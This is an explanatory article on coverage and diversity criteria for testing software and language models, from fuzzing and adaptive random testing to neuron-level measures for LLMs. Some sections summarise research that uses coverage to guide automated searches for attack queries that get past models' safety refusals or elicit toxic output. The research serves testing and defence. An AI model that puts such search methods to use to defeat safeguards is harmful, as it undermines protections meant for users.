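# Coverage criteria for exploring the output space of generative models

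## How do software testers use coverage and diversity to find bugs?

Software testers run a program on chosen inputs and check whether it behaves as it should. Almost every program accepts far more inputs than anyone could run, so testers need a way to judge whether they chose well. They usually use coverage, which measures how much of something, most often the program's code, a set of tests has exercised. A coverage criterion states what the tests should reach, such as every statement or every branch. Many testers also choose tests that differ from one another, because they expect to learn little from running two nearly identical ones.

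Generative models, which write text or draw pictures in reply to a prompt, raise the same problem. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, even to a single prompt, and the set of all of them is its output space. Some responses may be failures, meaning that they break a stated requirement, as when a medical assistant recommends a dangerous dose or a customer-service bot states a refund policy that doesn't exist. The person or system that decides which responses are failures is called the judge, or the oracle in software testing. A tester who reads a hundred responses and finds no failures would want to know how much of the output space they represent. Most ideas for answering that question come from decades of work on ordinary programs, including long disputes about whether coverage and diversity help at all.

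### How a language model produces a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure until it draws a token that marks the end.

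The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in light of the tokens before it:

P(response | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 90 percent at every step, a response made of 100 such tokens has a probability of only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Hardly any long response is therefore likely word for word, and running a prompt twice will usually give two different texts. Most of the differences are trivial. "The capital is Paris" and "Paris is the capital" are separate points in the output space, but few testers would count them separately. A group of responses that a tester treats as meaning the same thing is a semantic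 class, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of its members.

Temperature is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous. The software divides every score z by the temperature T before it applies the softmax, so that token i receives the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

With a vocabulary of just three tokens, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0, the effect looks like this:

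| Token score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely token. At zero, the software always picks that token, so a prompt has one response, apart from variation caused by small numerical differences between runs. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even but doesn't change their order. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes some responses impossible. A test result therefore applies to a model with particular sampling settings, and changing the temperature gives the tester a somewhat different program to test.

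Likelihood-based sampling draws responses with the probabilities that the model gives them. It takes little compute and needs no theory of where the failures are. Its closest counterpart in software testing is random testing, which has proved surprisingly hard to outperform.

### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on masses of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes or other unwanted behaviour. Modern fuzzers steer themselves by coverage. The loop, as Borgolte (2026), in *Who the Fuzz Cares About Code Coverage?*, lays it out, runs as follows:

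1. The fuzzer picks an input from a stored pool, which starts out with a few examples called seeds.
2. It mutates that input, for instance by changing some bytes.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input. Extra instructions in the program record which parts of the code the run passes through.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports a bug. If the run reached code that no earlier input had reached, the mutated input joins the pool. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.

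Fuzzers that track coverage are effective mostly because they keep the inputs that reach new code and mutate them further. A program that reads image files might check the header, then the dimensions, then the colour table, and a random string of bytes would almost never pass all three. A fuzzer that finds an input with a valid header keeps it and mutates it many times, eventually producing one with valid dimensions too. It then mutates that input to find one with a valid colour table.

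Testers measure code coverage because a test cannot reveal a fault in a statement it never executes. *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) bases the whole idea of coverage testing on this point. But a test can execute a faulty statement without revealing the fault. Borgolte gives the example of a loop that copies the user's input into a buffer with ten slots. Inputs of nine and twelve characters run exactly the same lines, but only the longer one writes past the end of the buffer, which may let an attacker take over the program. Once the shorter input has been tested, the longer one adds no code coverage. Borgolte compares this to checking that someone has entered every room of a building while ignoring what they carried in.

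Modern fuzzers stop gaining coverage after about 48 hours, according to Borgolte, partly because they keep only one input for each pattern of coverage, and that input may be too far from the next pattern. Borgolte's group built a fuzzer, StorFuzz, that also counts an input as new when it makes the program store new kinds of values in memory. StorFuzz found 50 previously unknown bugs in seven open-source projects, some of which Google's OSS-Fuzz had already been fuzzing for years. One bug, in the video player VLC, dated from 2011. StorFuzz also reached more code than rival fuzzers, though that was not its aim. Borgolte's group was testing its own tool, but new bugs in heavily fuzzed software are hard to dismiss. They suggest that what a fuzzer counts as "new" can matter more than additional computing time.

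It is unclear how well coverage predicts bugs. Böhme and colleagues, whom Borgolte quotes, concluded in 2022 that the fuzzer with the best coverage may not be the best at finding bugs. But a 2026 study by Madadi and colleagues, also among Borgolte's references, found that in Google's benchmark for fuzzers, a ranking by coverage agreed with a ranking by bugs more strongly than two independent rankings by bugs agreed with each other. Bugs are rare and unevenly distributed, so bug counts are noisy. Coverage is less noisy, so it can be a more reliable guide even if it is a mediocre proxy.

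Code coverage does not work for language models because every prompt runs essentially the same arithmetic, so one response would cover nearly all the code. Some researchers have therefore tried counting active neurons instead. The fuzzer's loop is easier to adapt because it works with any definition of novelty that a machine can check.

### Adaptive random testing

In random testing, the tester draws inputs without using the code as a guide. The inputs come from the input domain, the set of everything the program accepts, and each usually has an equal chance of being drawn. If a share θ of the inputs fails, the tester finds the first failure after 1/θ draws on average, whether the failing inputs are clustered or scattered across the domain.

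Chen, Leung and Mak (2004), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, argued that testers could benefit from spreading out their tests, because failing inputs tend to cluster. In their example, a programmer writes the condition x + y > 3 instead of x + y > 4. The program then fails for every pair of numbers whose sum is above 3 and at most 4, and these pairs form a continuous strip when plotted. Other faults produce compact blocks of failures, and in the third pattern they describe, the failures are isolated points. When failures form strips or blocks, a passing test suggests that nearby inputs would pass too, so the next test should be farther away.

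The method draws several random candidates, ten in the 2004 experiments, and measures the distance from each candidate to every test already run. It then runs the candidate whose nearest past test is farthest away. If E is the set of past tests, the winner is the candidate c with the largest value of

min over e in E of dist(c, e)

For example, a program accepts any number from 0 to 100 and fails on everything between 64 and 70, which the tester doesn't know. Tests at 20 and 90 have passed. The tester draws three candidates, 26, 50 and 75, whose nearest past tests are 6, 30 and 15 away. The tester runs 50 because it is farthest from any past test, and it passes. The next three candidates are 8, 68 and 95, with distances of 12, 18 and 5. The tester runs 68 and finds the fault on the fourth test overall, where random testing would have needed about 17 tests on average. These candidates are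 favorable, and a real run could easily take longer. If the same 6 percent of failing inputs had been isolated points scattered across the line, the pass at 50 would not have made a failure at 51 any less likely, so avoiding inputs near 50 would not have helped.

Chen, Leung and Mak tried the method on 12 small numerical programs in which they had planted errors. It needed fewer tests than random testing to reach the first failure in all 12, though in two the difference was too small to separate from chance. The reduction ranged from 1 to 52 percent and was at least 34 percent in nine programs. In the program *airy*, the average number of tests fell from 1,381 to 799. A method that finds one fault quickly could still be slow to find the second, so these first-failure results don't show how many distinct failures a spread-out set of tests would catch.

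In 2015 Chen and colleagues reviewed a proof that no strategy can cut the number of tests to the first failure by more than half, compared with random testing, unless it has information about where the failures are, such as which parts of the input domain failed before. This limit holds even if the tester knows the failing region's exact size and shape. The line example shows roughly why. A tester who knew that the failing region was 6 wide could place one point every 6 units, about 17 points, and one of them would have to fall inside the region. Running the points in random order, the tester would reach it after some 9 tests on average, compared with about 17 for random testing. Adaptive random testing already comes close to this limit in experiments, so spreading tests more evenly can add little.

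### The challenge from Arcuri and Briand

Halving the number of tests helps only if choosing them takes less time than running the ones saved. With ten candidates per round, the method computes ten distances for every past test in each round, so the total grows with the square of the number of tests. It therefore needs more computation per run saved when bugs are rarer, which is when testers most need help. If one input in a thousand fails and spreading the tests out halves the number needed from 1,000 to 500, the tester computes about 1.25 million distances to save 500 runs, or 2,500 per run saved. If one input in a million fails, the tester computes 2.5 million distances per run saved.

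Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, made the case against the method with the largest experiment yet run on it. They used nearly ten trillion test cases and 3,727 mutated programs, which are copies of ordinary programs with small artificial faults. They argued that earlier studies had relied on simulations or on programs that failed unrealistically often. Once they included the time for distance calculations, the method was "highly inefficient even on trivial problems". On a standard exercise, a program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while the adaptive method's running time was prohibitive. They also compared how often each method found at least one failure with the same small number of tests. Even in this comparison, which favours spreading tests out, the adaptive method did only slightly better.

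One of the papers Arcuri and Briand criticised came from Bertrand Meyer's group, which had extended the method to object-oriented programs. In *Testing insights*, Meyer agreed that the number of tests to the first fault is a poor measure and that a strategy should be judged by how many faults it uncovers over time. His group's own paper had reported that its method needed fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long to find the first fault. But Meyer objected to Arcuri and Briand's evidence, because he did not believe any insight into testing that rests on artificial faults. He argued that automatic mutation produces slips such as a minus sign in place of a plus, while the faults that matter come from errors in a programmer's reasoning. He also objected that the 3,727 mutants came from just 11 programs, and that the analysis of the shapes of failing regions used only the 780 mutants that were hardest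 to detect.

That concern about the shape of failing regions in real software is fair, and it applies equally to the 2004 experiments that introduced the method. But it does little to justify the amount of computation the method needs, because the algorithm's distance calculations grow quadratically whatever the faults look like.

A later paper, *A Cost-Effective Random Testing Method for Programs with Non-Numeric Inputs* (Barus, Chen and colleagues, 2016), gives a faster way to choose tests that differ from past ones. It describes each input by a handful of categories. A payment, for example, has a type (cheque, credit or stock item), a kind of customer, and a status (accepted or rejected). The distance between two inputs is the number of categories in which they differ. The algorithm keeps a running count of how many past tests had each value, so it doesn't have to compare a candidate with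 every past test. If n tests have run and m of them were cheques, a new cheque differs from n − m of them in type. Adding these numbers across the categories gives the candidate's total distance from all past tests, and the time per test no longer grows with the number of tests. The method beat random testing on 10 of 14 programs and performed about the same on three others. However, a candidate with a large total distance can still be close to one of the past tests.

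A sensible rule of thumb is to spread tests out when choosing one takes much less time than setting it up and running it, and otherwise to draw them at random (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing*, a review of 140 papers). Language models seem to meet the condition for spreading tests out, since a response can take seconds and cost money, while comparing two short texts takes a tiny fraction of that time. *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* (2025) has already applied the method to prompts.

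According to the survey, the method also works best when inputs have few dimensions and failures form a small number of compact regions, and testers can't assume either for natural language. Distance is also harder to define for text than for numbers. Huang and colleagues give the example of a program that checks dates. Compared character by character, "2019-01-3X" is very close to "2019-01-31" and far from "1998-12-24". But the two real dates take the program down the same path, while the malformed one triggers an error, so spacing inputs by spelling could lead a tester to choose both real dates and miss the error. Distance has to reflect how the program processes the input, so for a language model it has to measure something close to difference in meaning.

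### Partitions, and the price of a clever test

Coverage criteria usually divide the inputs into classes and require at least one test from each, an approach called partition testing. Its advantage over sampling at random from the whole domain is smaller than one might expect. In experiments recounted in *STADS* (2018), a paper that treats testing as the discovery of species, Duran and Ntafos found that sampling every class did only slightly better than random sampling. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) varied the conditions in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* and also concluded that partitioning is of little value.

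Small numbers make the result less mysterious. Of 100 possible inputs, 10 fail, and the tester can afford two tests. Two random draws find at least one failure 19 percent of the time. Now the tester splits the inputs into two classes and runs one test from each:

| Split of the 100 inputs | Where the 10 failures lie | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| No split, two random draws | Anywhere | 19% |
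| 50 and 50 | 5 in each half | 19% |
| 50 and 50 | All in one half | 20% |
| 10 and 90 | All in the class of 90 | 11% |
| 10 and 90 | The class of 10 is exactly the failures | 100% |

Partitioning greatly improves the chance of finding a failure when the classes match the failures, but it can reduce that chance when they don't, as when a tester runs half the tests on a tenth of the inputs and none of those inputs fail. Testers can avoid this harm by making the number of tests in each class proportional to the size of the class. For any program and any partition, the chance of finding a failure is then at least as high as with random testing, as Chen and colleagues explain in their 2015 review. It is strictly higher whenever the classes fail at different rates, but the gain can be small. If one class holds 10 percent of the inputs, the other holds 90 percent, and all the failures are in the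 larger class, then one test in the small class and nine in the large one give a 65.4 percent chance of finding a failure, compared with 65.1 percent for ten random tests.

This result should concern anyone who plans to sort a model's responses into classes. Filling in a grid of topics or tones finds more failures only to the extent that failures cluster in particular cells.

In *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, Böhme and Paul (2015) asked how much longer a systematic test could take than a random one before random testing became more efficient. They assumed that the systematic tester has a perfect partition, in which the inputs in each class either all fail or all work, and that every systematic test covers a new class. A random test takes 1 unit of time and a systematic test takes c. The tester's confidence x is the share of all inputs that lie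 in classes with at least one test.

The answer takes only a few lines. After n random tests, a class that holds a share p of the inputs is still unvisited with a probability of about e⁻ⁿᵖ. The expected share of unvisited inputs is therefore the sum of pe⁻ⁿᵖ over all k classes. Whatever p is, the term pe⁻ⁿᵖ cannot exceed 1/(en), so the unvisited share is at most k/(en), and random testing reaches confidence x after at most about k/(e(1 − x)) tests. The systematic tester needs about kx tests, each costing c. Random testing is therefore the faster method whenever

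c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x))

For a confidence of 90 percent, the limit is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the perfect systematic test has to take less than 41. In their experiments, Böhme and Paul found that the systematic method often had to be considerably faster than that to be more efficient than random testing. When all classes are the same size, for example, the two methods are equally efficient when a systematic test takes about 26 milliseconds.

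Confidence in this sense weights every class by its size, so a rare failure hardly affects it. The second measure, the number of errors found in a fixed time, gives rare failures more weight. Under this measure, the limit on c depends on the smallest failing class. When that class is so small that random testing will probably miss it in the time allowed, the limit is roughly the size of an average class divided by the size of the smallest failing one. If the rarest failure is a thousand times smaller than the average class, a systematic test could in principle take up to a thousand times as long as a random one and still be worth running. In simulations, too, the systematic method could take much longer per test and still be worthwhile when a few classes were huge and very many were tiny. A language model's responses plausibly follow a similar distribution, with a few stock answers taking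 most of the probability.

Random testing finds new classes quickly at first and then ever more slowly, while the systematic method keeps a steady pace. Böhme and Paul therefore suggest starting with random testing and switching when the systematic method is expected to find more new classes per unit of time. In 24,000 simulations, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or beat both.

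Their model assumes that the same input always gives the same output. This assumption fails for a language model at any temperature above zero. The same prompt can pass on one run and fail on the next, so a single run does not show which class it belongs to. This is one reason for testers of language models to look at the outputs.

### Output uniqueness

The closest classical precedent for covering an output space is a criterion called output uniqueness, which selects tests that produce outputs no earlier test produced. It requires no access to the code. *Coverage and fault detection of the output-uniqueness test selection criteria* (Alshahwan and Harman, 2014) studied it on six web applications. As Alshahwan summarises in *Output Diversity as a Test Selection Criterion*, sets of tests with more unique outputs also covered more code. The average correlation was 0.85 with statement coverage,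 0.83 with branch coverage and 0.97 with path coverage, which counts the distinct routes through the program. Output uniqueness found 92 percent of the real faults that branch coverage found, and a further 47 percent that the code-based methods had missed.

The faults were real, which answers Meyer's complaint about mutants. However, six applications is a small sample, and web applications may suit the criterion unusually well. A web application that returns a different page has usually taken a different path through its code, which would largely explain the correlation with path coverage. The link between outputs and code paths is much weaker in a language model. At ordinary temperatures, nearly every long response has unique wording, so a count of unique outputs would measure little besides the sample size. The criterion is useful for language models only if the tester first decides which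 responses count as the same.

Alshahwan and Harman used outputs to judge tests. *Output sampling for output diversity in automatic unit test generation* (Menéndez, Boreale and colleagues, 2020) presents OutGen, a tool that uses outputs to generate tests. It aims to make every possible output about equally likely. For example, if a function returns 1 for one in a million of its inputs and 0 for the rest, random inputs will almost never produce a 1, but a tool that samples outputs evenly will produce a 1 half the time. That tool would find a bug in the code that returns 1 almost immediately.

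OutGen translates the program into a logical formula that links inputs to outputs, which an automatic solver can process. Random hash functions then divide the possible outputs into groups of roughly equal size, and the solver looks for inputs whose outputs fall in the chosen groups. Menéndez and colleagues compared OutGen with random testing, methods that diversify inputs and several other test generators, on programs from three collections. OutGen improved bug detection by up to 963 percent. It also improved the mutation score, which is the share of deliberately broken copies of a program that the tests can distinguish from the original, by up to 4,150 percent. Those are best cases, and a percentage gain that large usually means that the competing method detected very little. In absolute terms, 70 percent of OutGen's test sets detected the defect, and the average mutation score was as high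 as 92 percent.

OutGen does this for small units of code, where the whole function fits into a formula that a solver can handle. A language model has billions of weights, and no current solver could find the prompt and random draws that would produce a desired kind of response. Testers of a language model can only sample outputs and use them to decide what to try next.

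## Can coverage be measured inside the network instead?

A neural network runs nearly the same code on every input, and what it has learned is in its weights, the numbers the code multiplies by. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) showed that code coverage therefore reveals little. In most of the networks tested, one randomly chosen input executed 100 percent of the code but activated less than 10 percent of the neurons.

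Pei and colleagues proposed counting the neurons that a set of tests activates, instead of the lines of code it runs. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a single number, its activation. In a network that recognises images, one neuron might respond to wheels and another to noses. They reasoned that if a set of tests leaves most neurons inactive, it has probably left most of the learned rules untested.

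### Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold t on at least one test. If T is the set of tests, N is the set of neurons and φ(x, n) is the activation of neuron n on input x, then

NC(T) = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for some x in T}| / |N|

This treats a neuron as a switch. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) proposed a finer measure in *DeepGauge*, called k-multisection coverage. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data, cuts that range into k equal sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach:

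KMNC(T) = Σ over n in N of (sections of n reached by some x in T) / (k × |N|)

Take a layer of four neurons that all ranged from 0 to 1 in training, with a threshold of 0.5 and k = 4, so that each section is 0.25 wide. Three inputs produce these activations:

| Neuron | Input A | Input B | Input C | Ever above 0.5? | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Yes | 2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes | 2 |
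| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes | 3 |

Neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75 percent, and k-multisection coverage is 8/16, or 50 percent. Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. With the same three inputs, it is 100 percent at a threshold of 0.15 and 50 percent at 0.75.

Both formulas treat each neuron separately, and neither includes the network's output. Suppose a fourth input, D, produces activations of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9. Each value falls in a section that its neuron has already reached, so D adds nothing to either score. But D is the first input to make neurons 1 and 4 highly active together. If the network fails only on that combination, the tester needs D to find the fault.

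Pei and colleagues argued for neuron coverage with an example that has the same problem. They imagined a network that mistakes a clown for a car because its "nose" and "red" neurons are both active. Pictures of an ordinary face and a red car would cover both neurons without anyone testing a clown. Counting combinations of neurons would solve this in principle, but 40 neurons that are each on or off have more than a trillion combinations.

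### Early results with image classifiers

DeepXplore gave the same input to several networks trained for the same task and treated disagreement as a sign of error, so nobody had to label the inputs. It then changed the input in small steps to increase both the disagreement and the neuron coverage. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. In one case, a slightly darker photograph made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. Because the search also targeted disagreement directly, these errors are weak evidence of how much coverage contributed.

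Later work was less encouraging. *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong and colleagues, 2019) reports that coverage has only a limited correlation with robustness, which is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023) compared neuron criteria with the diversity of image features, which are numerical descriptions of an image computed by an already trained network. Feature diversity was a better indicator of how many faults a set of images would reveal, and it can be measured without looking inside the network under test.

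### Following a language model as it writes

A language model runs again for each token it writes, so every neuron has a new activation at each step. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024), in *LeCov*, defined nine criteria that take this into account:

- Four criteria cover attention heads, the parts of the model that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A head's output is a long list of numbers, so these criteria summarise it by its mean, variance, skewness or kurtosis and then count sections, as k-multisection coverage does.
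- Three cover neurons. One counts a neuron if it crosses a threshold at any step, another if it is among the most active in its layer at any step, and the third only if it crosses the threshold repeatedly during one response.
- Two cover uncertainty. They divide the range of the model's entropy, or of its average output likelihood, into sections and count how many it reaches.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens:

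H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. Of the nine criteria, the two that measure uncertainty come closest to describing outputs, but a single long response can contain both low-entropy and high-entropy steps. In LLaMA2-7B, tests that started from one category of question covered 73 percent of the entropy sections. Starting from all the categories raised this only to 85 percent.

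Xie and colleagues also used their criteria to guide a fuzzing loop, which kept a mutated question if it increased coverage. On average, 76 percent of the guided tests of LLaMA2-7B produced an untruthful or toxic response, compared with 57 percent for the rival methods. For Vicuna, another open model, the figures were 49 and 43 percent. The simplest neuron criterion, which counts any neuron that crosses the threshold once, was usually the best guide. This is a little surprising, because tests from a single category of question already covered 83 to 91 percent of the neurons by this measure, leaving little new coverage to reward. The criterion may have helped partly by keeping the queue of mutants short.

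These success rates count every failing test. The mutations replaced, deleted, inserted or swapped words and added punctuation, so a single question that the model answers wrongly however it is worded could produce several failures.

### Redundant, ordinary and attack queries

A criterion that measures variety should rise very little when the tester adds rewordings of old queries. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* on four models, from OPT-125M (125 million parameters) to Gemma-2-27B (27 billion). They started with 1,500 ordinary queries and added 500 of one of three kinds: rewordings, which they checked by hand for similar answers; plain harmful requests, which a safety-trained model should refuse; or attack queries, which aim to get past such refusals.

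The table shows the average increase in coverage across the four models, measured in the attention layers at the last token of the query:

| Criterion | 500 rewordings | 500 plain harmful requests | 500 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 6.2% | 15.2% |
| Neurons ever among the 10 most active in their layer | 7.5% | 11.3% | 17.4% |
| Distinct patterns of most active neurons | 33.0% | 24.6% | 33.0% |
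| Number of activation clusters | 24.1% | 23.3% | 45.9% |
| Spread and correlation of activations within layers | 2.8% | 1.7% | 44.0% |

Zhou and colleagues preferred the first two criteria, which separated rewordings from attacks fairly consistently across the models. The pattern count could not separate them at all. Adding 500 queries to 1,500 makes the set 33.3 percent larger, so a 33.0 percent increase in the pattern count means that nearly every query counted as new.

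The experiment didn't test adding 500 more ordinary queries that aren't rewordings, so the larger increase for attack queries could simply mean that they look unusual. Two of the models, OPT-125M and Pythia-12B, had no safety training for an attack to get past, yet Pythia-12B had the largest increase in neuron coverage of the four, at 24.1 percent. All four models received queries from the same set, so the label "attack" describes the query and not how a particular model answered.

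Zhou and colleagues also measured coverage as the models wrote their responses. In the three larger models, the coverage gap between attack queries and rewordings was widest at the last token of the query and shrank as the response went on. Because the criterion worked best in these models before any response existed, it was mostly measuring the variety of the prompts.

A small search on Llama-2-7B gave a promising result. Over five rounds, one method continued from the query that increased coverage most, and another continued from a randomly chosen query. The guided method produced 6 successful attacks in the first round and 32 in the fifth, compared with 2 and 12 for the random one. The trial used only five starting queries and didn't measure how many of the successes were distinct failures.

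### Coverage of safety-relevant directions

Most of a model's internal activity has nothing to do with safety. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, therefore discarded most of it before measuring coverage. Their method has four steps:

1. Run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record its hidden states, the lists of numbers that its middle layers compute for each prompt.
2. Find the 64 directions along which these states vary most, using a standard technique called principal component analysis.
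3. Measure how far each test prompt lies along each direction. If h(x) is the prompt's hidden state, μ the average state of the 100 harmful prompts and vⱼ the direction, the score is fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ).
4. Count what the tests reached. The simplest of the six criteria is the share of directions on which at least one test prompt scored above 5.

Another criterion counts pairs of directions that are active in the same prompt, which deals with a small part of the clown problem. With 64 directions there are only 2,016 pairs.

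Wei and colleagues tested three models with about 7 billion parameters on two collections of harmful prompts, SorryBench and ORBench. They added different kinds of prompts to a base set and compared the average change in their six criteria with the average change in five neuron-level ones:

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench |
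|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful attacks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Coverage under the neuron criteria rose far more with harmless prompts than with successful attacks, but the size of the increase varied widely between criteria. Plain neuron coverage was already close to 100 percent and hardly changed. Most of the 43.3 percent average came from two criteria based on the most active neurons, one of which had started from only about five patterns.

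In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues mixed harmful prompts with rewordings and harmless ones in equal parts, and ranked batches by the coverage they would add. With half the SorryBench batches selected, RACC's combined score had a valid ratio of 70 percent. The neuron criteria had a ratio of 25 percent, below the 50 percent or so that a random order would give.

RACC also tracked the variety of risks. When 100 prompts came from ten categories of harm instead of two, its combined score rose by 52 percent, while the neuron average rose by 1 percent. However, it measures variety only along directions that its calibration prompts reveal, so it could miss a type of failure missing from those prompts. When Wei and colleagues calibrated it on two categories and tested it on two others, the score was 25 percent lower than when the categories matched.

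A high score on these directions doesn't mean that the model failed, either. In one ORBench example, the prompt that added most to pair coverage was a reasonable question, "Can you explain your approach to protecting user data from hackers?" It activated 24 directions at once and so covered 276 pairs.

### Four tests of neuron coverage

To find out whether coverage responds to errors or just to new inputs, a tester needs pairs of small input changes, one that doesn't change the model's answer and one that makes it wrong. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) built sets of such changes in *Antidote or Placebo?*. In one example, the model judges whether two questions are equivalent. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" does. The researchers tested seven coverage criteria on the three main types of transformer, with BERT, T5 and Llama-2 as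 the main examples, on tasks including text classification, translation and summarisation.

The test of the first question, error revealing, started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly and added either harmless misspellings and similar noise, or changes that caused errors. Summed over all 33 combinations of criterion and model type, coverage rose by 275.7 percentage points with noise and 284.9 with errors. The difference averages about 0.3 percentage points per combination, and noise produced 97 percent as much new coverage as errors did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage contains some information about errors, but very little. The clearest exception was neuron coverage at a high threshold in decoder-only models, the type that includes Llama-2, where noise added 1.9 points and errors added 4.1. At a low threshold, BERT's coverage was already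 100 percent, so no error could have increased it.

The second question was whether coverage reflects how widely the tests are distributed. Ren and colleagues compared the original texts with two sets of near-copies, each made by slightly altering a small sample of the originals. One set was the same size as the original set and the other was larger. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest. This order held in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for text generation.

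That apparent success depends on an odd standard, because a criterion passes only if its score rises when the tester adds more near-copies of the same texts. Zhou and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues, would count a large increase of this kind as a defect. In BERT, the criterion that counts activations outside the training range rose from 32 to 42 percent when the set of near-copies grew, while the varied originals reached only 50 percent. A tester who saw 42 percent could not tell whether it came from a moderately varied set or a large set of near-copies.

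The third question was about sample fairness, which here means balance between categories. They compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 cases. This supports using coverage to notice a missing category, but because the model had classified every text correctly, it doesn't show whether coverage helps find failures.

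The fourth question was whether coverage can guide fuzzing. Ren and colleagues used each method to generate 10,000 mutated texts from 1,000 originals. Random mutation produced 1,589 texts that changed the model's classification. Mutation guided by neuron coverage produced 1,604, a difference easily explained by chance. Two criteria based on activations outside the training range produced 1,815 and 1,801, and all three criteria together produced 2,045, which is 4.56 percentage points more than random mutation. In the text-generation tasks, the combined method reduced a standard measure of output quality by 10.7 percent, compared with 7.1 percent for random mutation.

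Finding over 25% more failures could be useful. The combined guidance took about 265 seconds for classification and over two hours for generation, but Ren and colleagues did not report how long random mutation took, so it is unclear whether random mutation would have found as many failures given the same time. They also counted failing inputs, many of which may be versions of the same few failures.

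### Does new activity mean new behaviour?

The case for internal coverage rests partly on the inference that new activity in the network indicates new behaviour. The experiments with rewordings and harmless misspellings are strong evidence against this, since coverage rose while the answers stayed the same or nearly the same. This is unsurprising, because a network has to represent many input details that don't affect its answer, including spelling, word order and topic.

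Conversely, new behaviour can occur without new coverage. A language model computes next-token probabilities from its activations, so different probabilities require different activations somewhere. But a coverage criterion records only a rough summary of those activations, such as which neurons have crossed a threshold, and input D in the example above shows that new behaviour can leave this summary unchanged.

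Sampling can also cause failures that activation coverage doesn't help find. Suppose a prompt leads the model to begin with "No" 99 percent of the time and "Yes" 1 percent of the time, and the responses that begin with "Yes" are failures. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, so one run achieves all the coverage possible at that point. But that run has only a 1 percent chance of producing the failure, and the tester would need 69 runs for an even chance of seeing it. A criterion that follows the whole response, like those in LeCov, might register something new after the model writes "Yes", but by then the tester has already drawn the failing response.

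### Access and remaining uses

All these criteria require the model's internal activations. Outsiders can get these if the weights are public, but not if they can only send prompts to a hosted model. K-multisection coverage also needs each neuron's range on the training data, which Zhou and colleagues considered too slow to compute for large language models. Storing the hidden states for 8,000 queries took them 5.2 terabytes. Ren and colleagues could run the criterion because they used far smaller task datasets. The largest model in any of these studies has 27 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results apply to much larger models.

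The scores are hard to compare even for the same model. At a threshold of 0.25, Zhou and colleagues measured neuron coverage in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model at 51 percent in the attention layers and 77 percent in the other main type of layer. Ren and colleagues got 97 percent for Llama-2 on their classification tasks, and Wei and colleagues got 99 percent. The three studies used different tests and measured different things, so a target such as "95 percent neuron coverage" has no fixed meaning.

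Internal measurements can still help a developer compare two sets of tests under identical settings, or choose which prompts to send to a slow or expensive judge. RACC looks better suited to this than plain neuron coverage if the developer already knows which kinds of harm to look for. Activations can also help detect known kinds of attack. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on the number of active neurons in each block of layers, and it distinguished ordinary queries from attacks with an average accuracy of 93.6 percent across three models. Developers who want to repair a failure may also care which internal mechanism produced a response, since different mechanisms can produce the same text.

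## When do two outputs or two failures count as different?

Several of the experiments described so far counted failing tests without checking how many of them were the same failure. To count distinct failures, a tester needs a rule for telling them apart, and two reasonable rules can give very different totals for the same responses. Software testers have dealt with this problem for years, because a single bug can cause thousands of crashes.

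### Crashes and bugs

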